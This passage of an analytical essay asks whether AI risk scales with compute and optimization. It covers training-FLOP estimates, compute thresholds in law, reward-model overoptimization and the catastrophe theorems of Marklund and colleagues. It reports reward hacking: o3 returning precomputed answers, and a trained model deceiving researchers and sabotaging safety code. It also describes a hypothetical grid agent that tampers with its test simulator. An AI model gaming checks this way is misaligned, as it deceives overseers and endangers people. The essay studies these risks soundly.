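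A defender of counting could reply that the count covers only the final training run and leaves out the many experiments OpenAI runs to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total. It also uses more compute to answer, because it reasons at length first.

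This is a fair reply, but it makes the count harder to define. If a large model writes training text for a small one, the large model's training might belong in the small one's total. Experiments raise a similar problem because the same experiment may help with several later models. The total depends on what someone counts as part of the system, as it did for storms and brains.

### How much a FLOP can do

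Researchers measure changes in method by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that paper found that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

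More recent estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about 6 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The analysis compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and gets a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how it averages the levels. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and gives a factor of 10 a year as a best guess.

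| Source | Fall in compute needed per year | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 times | 2 to 6 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 times | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | All training, author's judgement |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 times | All training, author's expectation for the coming year |

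The ranges are wide because few models have public compute figures, and a single unusual model can change a trend. The full table in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, on the forum LessWrong, shows compute needs falling about 30,000-fold a year at one level of ability and only halving at the next level up. A critic in the comments blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He withdrew that claim after removing both models lowered the higher average only from 57 to 44 times a year and left the lower one at 16. He still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

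Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute needs would fall about 240-million-fold in a year, but the comparison shows only that the two companies used different methods.

The studies also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a stronger model that already exists, which is easier because developers can train a small model on the large one's answers and already know that the result is possible. Improving the best models without more compute may be much harder.

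Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, and the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer therefore saved proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

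Gundlach and colleagues then estimated where the gains up to 2023 had come from. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer and a better balance between parameters and text, accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as proven that progress has favoured large runs. That seems too confident, because the transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated from these to runs many thousands of times larger. Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but thinks better training data also explains much of the progress.

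On any of these estimates, the same number of FLOP achieves more in later years. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP does what would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the same run does what would have taken 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is more than any developer is known to have used.

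### A year of simulation

Storms and AI models have no common unit, but a simulated storm is made of FLOP just as a training run is. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs simulations of climate, exploding stars and new materials. To simulate weather, a program divides the air into boxes and repeatedly calculates how heat, water and wind pass between neighbouring boxes. Frontier performs about 1.35 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard speed test, so a year at that speed would come to:

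1.35 × 10^18 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the largest AI training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute for such runs has grown about fivefold a year. The Frontier supercomputer would take about two years and four months to perform 10^26 operations, and about 12 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4.

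Real simulations run far below this speed because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. On a test designed to resemble such work, Frontier reaches about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 4.4 × 10^23 operations in a year. At that rate, it would take more than a thousand years to match the number of operations used to train Grok 4.

A multiplication counts as one FLOP regardless of the precision of the numbers. The standard test uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which hold two to four digits, because rounding errors do little harm in training. On a test that allows lower precision, Frontier reaches about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform as many operations as Grok 4's training used in about a year and a half.

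One machine's yearly total can therefore range from 4 × 10^23 to nearly 4 × 10^26 operations, depending on the work and the precision. Even so, a few months of simulation can use as many operations as training a capable language model. The simulation produces a picture of how the air or a star may behave, while the training produces a program that can write code and answer questions about chemistry. Only the training run was a search. Simulations would also be part of a search if weapon designers used them to choose between bombs, but the number of operations would be the same.

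### Why laws still count operations

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

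California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California counts operations used for later fine-tuning toward the total, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's technology department must regularly recommend whether to update the definitions.

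Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Regulators want to know which models need attention before anyone uses them, but a model's abilities become clear only after training. Developers have to budget for compute in advance, can measure it cheaply, and can't easily do without it. Heim and Koessler propose using the operation count as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They don't think the count should determine which precautions a developer has to take, because that decision requires testing the model itself.

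In the same year, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that add little to the operation count. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

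Later evidence supports parts of both positions. The results of Mertens and colleagues favour a filter, since compute accounted for most of the performance of the best models up to March 2025. But GPT-5 is the kind of case Hooker described. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models would have been above the EU's threshold and below the American one. An estimate cited in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong Chinese model from September 2025, at only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be below both thresholds.

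*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a compute threshold has to come down as methods improve. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the same drop takes less than seven months. Eventually developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulation based on compute would probably be unworkable.

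Heim and Koessler's filter is still useful for finding the largest training runs, as long as regulators keep adjusting the threshold and have another way to catch efficient models. Hooker is right that a fixed threshold will not work for long. Neither side treats the operation count itself as a measure of danger.

Frontier could pass 10^25 FLOP in 86 days of simulation at full speed, but the EU threshold would not apply because it covers only general-purpose AI models. The American laws also cover only models that people can adapt to many tasks. Lawmakers first chose a class of similar systems and then used the count to pick out the largest. If one model in such a class took a hundred times as much compute to train as another, with similar methods and data, a regulator has good reason to expect it to be more capable. A regulator can't compare a storm with a language model this way, because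 a storm has no loss to plot against its operations and no training method to hold fixed.

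## Whether harm from AI systems grows with optimization

The objection to premise 4 is that an operation spent on search may be far more dangerous than an operation in a storm. It doesn't follow that more search always means more danger. Bitcoin mining, one of the largest searches computers carry out, is a counterexample.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that records its transactions in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner's machine combines the transactions with an arbitrary number and puts the result through a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. The block is valid only if the output falls below a threshold. Otherwise the machine changes the number and tries again.

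The expected number of tries is the network's "difficulty" multiplied by 2^32. The network resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that a block arrives about every ten minutes. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026, so:

hashes per block = 1.4509 × 10^14 × 2^32 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23

bits of optimization = log₂(6.2 × 10^23) ≈ 79

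At 144 blocks a day, the Bitcoin network computes about 9 × 10^25 hashes daily. If each hash counts as one operation, the network performs as many operations every five and a half days as Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4. But a hash involves far more work than a FLOP, roughly 4,000 simple integer operations. If those are counted instead, the network matches the training run every two minutes.

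Bitcoin mining hits a tiny target 144 times a day, and the target contains only numbers. It does some harm through the electricity it uses. At 20 joules per trillion hashes, the network would draw about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. But the machines don't look for more electricity or try to stay switched on. Their owners look for cheap power and better chips, and some owners presumably turned their machines off between 29 October and 14 November 2026, when the price of a bitcoin fell from about $81,000 to $64,000, blocks arrived late, and the network cut the difficulty by 9 per cent.

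Strong search alone doesn't produce a dangerous agent. Mining is a crude kind of search, because a failed hash gives no hint about what to try next, as in the all-or-nothing string puzzle. A miner therefore gets 79 bits only by making about 2^79 tries, and mining shows little about search guided by a model. But a chess engine does use a model, and it isn't dangerous either.

### Optimizing a slightly wrong target

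Mining has a target its designers can specify exactly. Chatbot developers want good answers, which are much harder to specify, so they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then optimize the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization increases. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. This model compared pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the gold scores of its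 answers.

One method was best-of-n sampling, which takes the answer with the highest proxy score from n answers written by the language model. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the answers from the original ones. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become.

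For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Suppose u is an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original answers are spread evenly over u, while the best of n has density n × u^(n−1). The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so:

KL = average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold scores fitted these curves:

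best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The score starts at zero by definition, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. It would then decline, but would not return to zero until n reached about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

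Noise in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, both following bell curves with the same spread. Half of any gain in the score is then error, so true quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

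Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, so even KL is not a consistent measure of optimization across methods.

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers by the proxy's ranking amounts to about 17 bits of optimization on average. Quality can therefore start to fall with far less optimization than Bitcoin miners apply to every block. The harm in these experiments was worse text, as measured by another model. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

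### Later measurements

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, and they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization a proxy can take if developers train it on more comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. They also proved a limit on the average gain in true quality:

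gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. The ceiling explains why quality stops improving, but it doesn't predict that quality will fall.

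Extra data helps surprisingly little. If the best achievable gain is proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40 per cent. In the experiments, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent. The results show that returns diminish sharply, but they don't identify the exact formula.

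### Cheating on tests

Developers often train coding models by running automatic tests on the programs the models write. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether this affects a model's behaviour in other situations. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

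As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to getting its code to pass. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to deceive them in half of its responses. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left some of the misbehaviour in coding tasks.

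In a variation on the experiment that bears on whether the amount of optimization matters, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Two models can therefore learn to cheat about equally well and differ greatly in how they otherwise behave. The researchers had deliberately taught the model to cheat and chosen tasks where it could, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training has this effect.

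METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, found cheating in models it had not trained to cheat. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks and 0.7 per cent of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one of these tasks, o3 had to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead. In June 2026, METR also described cheating by a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that its own estimates of how long a task the model could complete were not robust.

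These results partly support the objection. A system that searches for a high score can find ways to get it that its designers neither wanted nor foresaw. But the target in these experiments was the score, and the systems could reach it by editing files. The results don't show how often a better optimizer with more to gain would do something that killed people.

### When a wrong target is catastrophic

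In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to fill this gap with mathematics. They accept that most known reward hacking is benign, and look for conditions under which optimizing a proxy must end in catastrophe. Their results concern "consequentialist" objectives, which score a system by outcomes, such as whether a patient is cured, rather than by the actions themselves, such as how closely they imitate a person's.

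They compare two robots. One is controlled by an untrained network, which contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes, so the robot will probably fall over and lie there. The other is superintelligent and has a thorough model of the world, but its reward function is an untrained network, so its goal is arbitrary. It would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, which would probably be terrible for people. They define catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold that lies between the levels the two robots reach.

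Their main theorem says how much information about people's true preferences the proxy must contain to keep a fully capable optimizer above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × D

D = s × log₂(s/v) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − v))

Here s is the safety threshold, v is a little above the value of perfectly pursuing an arbitrary goal, and a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If s is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The factor 1/a is there because any one safe outcome may be impossible to reach, so the proxy has to identify many.

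Marklund and colleagues suggest that the figure rises from half a gigabyte, which doesn't sound prohibitive, to millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent that runs a company's software. The conclusion depends heavily on a and v, which nobody has measured. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, although people's preferences clearly have patterns. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which similar outcomes share a value, but argue that this helps little if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach.

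Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is more optimistic about learning such patterns. AI systems have learned what human faces look like, and the faces they generate almost never lack a nose. She thinks a system that learned human values as well as that might be close enough. But the programs she describes produce typical faces, while an optimizer selects whatever scores highest. Gao and colleagues' proxies were good enough to improve ordinary answers, but they failed when the language model was optimized further against them. Her argument is therefore stronger for systems that imitate people than for systems that maximize a learned score.

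Marklund and colleagues also prove that if some uninformed policies are better than others in the true environment, a suitable proxy with very little information can still be useful. A limited amount of optimization then does better than ignorance. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and it agrees with the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy grade the harm an AI system does against two reference points. The first is the value of the future if nobody deploys the system, and the second is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far the system moves the world from the first towards the second. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but it moves the world only a minute fraction of that distance. By the same standard, a chatbot whose answers have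 declined from their best does no harm until it leaves people worse off than they would be without it.

### The amount, the target and the means

A simple model shows why the amount of optimization doesn't determine the risk. Suppose one in a million randomly generated plans would be catastrophic, and a system considers n such plans and carries out the one it ranks highest. If n is 1, the risk is one in a million.

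If the system's target ranks catastrophic plans highest, the risk is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n. It roughly doubles when n goes from 1 to 2, and reaches 63 per cent when n is a million. If the target ranks those plans lowest, the system picks one only when all n plans are catastrophic, so the risk is (10^−6)^n, or one in a trillion when n is 2. If the ranking is unrelated to the danger, the risk stays at one in a million for any n. If the system can't carry out any catastrophic plan, the risk is zero however many plans it considers.

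More optimization can thus raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on the target, the range of actions the system can choose from, and its access to the world outside the computer:

| System | Amount of optimization | Target | Possible actions | Access to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | 79 bits per block | A hash below a threshold | Trying another number | Sends finished blocks to the network |
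| Chess engine | Up to 205 bits per game | Won positions | Legal moves | Only through the game |
| Best-of-n, Gao and colleagues | Up to about 17 bits | A high score from a proxy | Picking one of n answers | None |
| o3 in METR's tests | Not measured | A high test score | Writing and running code | The computers used for the test |
| Power-grid agent, Marklund and colleagues | Very high (hypothetical) | Few outages and passed tests | Changing the grid's software | A working power grid |

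The last row is a thought experiment about a coding agent that manages software for a power company. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Altering the simulator resembles what coding models have done in real tests, but here it could lead to a disastrous blackout. If the agent could only suggest changes and an engineer reviewed each one, it might find the same loophole and do no damage.

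The rows of the table are also harder to separate in practice, because more search can widen a system's access. A system that can write and run code may find a way past the limits its designers intended, so they can't treat its access as fixed.

### Whether capable systems must have strong goals

The power-grid agent does damage because it pursues its target by any route available. Grace doubts that all capable AI systems will be like this, arguing that "goal-directedness" covers very different things. A utility maximizer always takes the action that best serves a single fixed measure of value. For many such measures, it has a reason to control everything that could help, which puts it in conflict with everyone else. But no physical system can do all the calculations needed to always find the best action, so real systems only approximate a utility maximizer, to varying degrees.

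A thermostat is at the weak end of Grace's spectrum. A better one might also open windows, and an extreme one might buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at the right temperature. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay near the weak end. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to tidy it or trying to improve itself.

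Economic pressure doesn't clearly favour strongly goal-directed systems either. Users want systems that achieve goals without constant supervision, but they don't want damaging side effects. If a strong maximizer goes wrong whenever its instructions are slightly off, buyers have a reason to choose a weaker system. Grace notes that employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways. She concedes that buyers will probably choose more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

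Another argument for strong goals is that inconsistent systems have a reason to correct themselves. Grace replies that a correction may not help. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. She accepts that most corrections probably make a system more consistent, but it would take experiments to find out how quickly this happens and how consistent a system must be to be dangerous.

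Marklund and colleagues give a reason to expect stronger goals in the most valuable systems. People hope that AI will do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancers that doctors can't treat now. A designer can't program fixed responses for such a task, or train a system to imitate someone who has already done it. The designer can only reward the result and let the system search for a way to get it. This argument applies best to open problems and hardly at all to tidying a house.

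The reward-hacking experiments are also evidence against the weakest form of goal-directedness. Grace says we shouldn't expect a system made of reflexes to find strange new routes to its goal, and coding models have found such routes. But finding a loophole in a test shows much weaker goal-directedness than trying to control everything that might help. The study by Everitt and colleagues described earlier found that most language models didn't fully use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. The evidence suggests that today's systems are somewhere in the middle of Grace's spectrum, but it doesn't show that they must move to the strongly goal-directed end as they improve.

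### Obedient systems and dangerous users

Even if Grace is right, a system with weak goals can be dangerous in the hands of someone with strong ones. She points out that a system without goals could do nearly the same intellectual work as one with goals if a person decided what needed doing and asked for each part. Nielsen worries mainly about this possibility, because he thinks a superintelligence would give people dangerous power whether or not it ever escaped their control.

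Nielsen's example of a dangerous user is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, including some with scientific training. Its leaders predicted the apocalypse, then tried to bring it about. They had programmes for chemical and biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, according to a historian Nielsen cites. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It had the intention, the money and a good deal of material, but not much skill, and Nielsen fears that AI will "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

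Developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, which gives some protection. Nielsen doubts that this protection will last, because armies and some open-source developers will want systems without such limits, and the techniques that make a system safe also make it easier to build an unsafe one. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clearer goal than withholding dangerous knowledge, because people disagree about which truths a system should withhold.

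Nielsen thinks the best reply is that other safeguards will prevent harm. Governments can control the equipment that makes DNA, companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and police can watch groups like Aum Shinrikyo, all with help from AI. Societies have usually handled new technologies this way, by fixing problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but he doubts it will last if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt, especially if some weapons turn out to be much easier to build than to defend against.

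When a user is hostile, harm could grow with optimization even if the system does exactly what the user asks. A better search would bring the user closer to a working weapon, and understanding the request exactly would make things worse. The same search could help someone else find a vaccine, so the balance of harm and benefit depends on who has access, how many of them want to do harm, and whether defenders can act in time.
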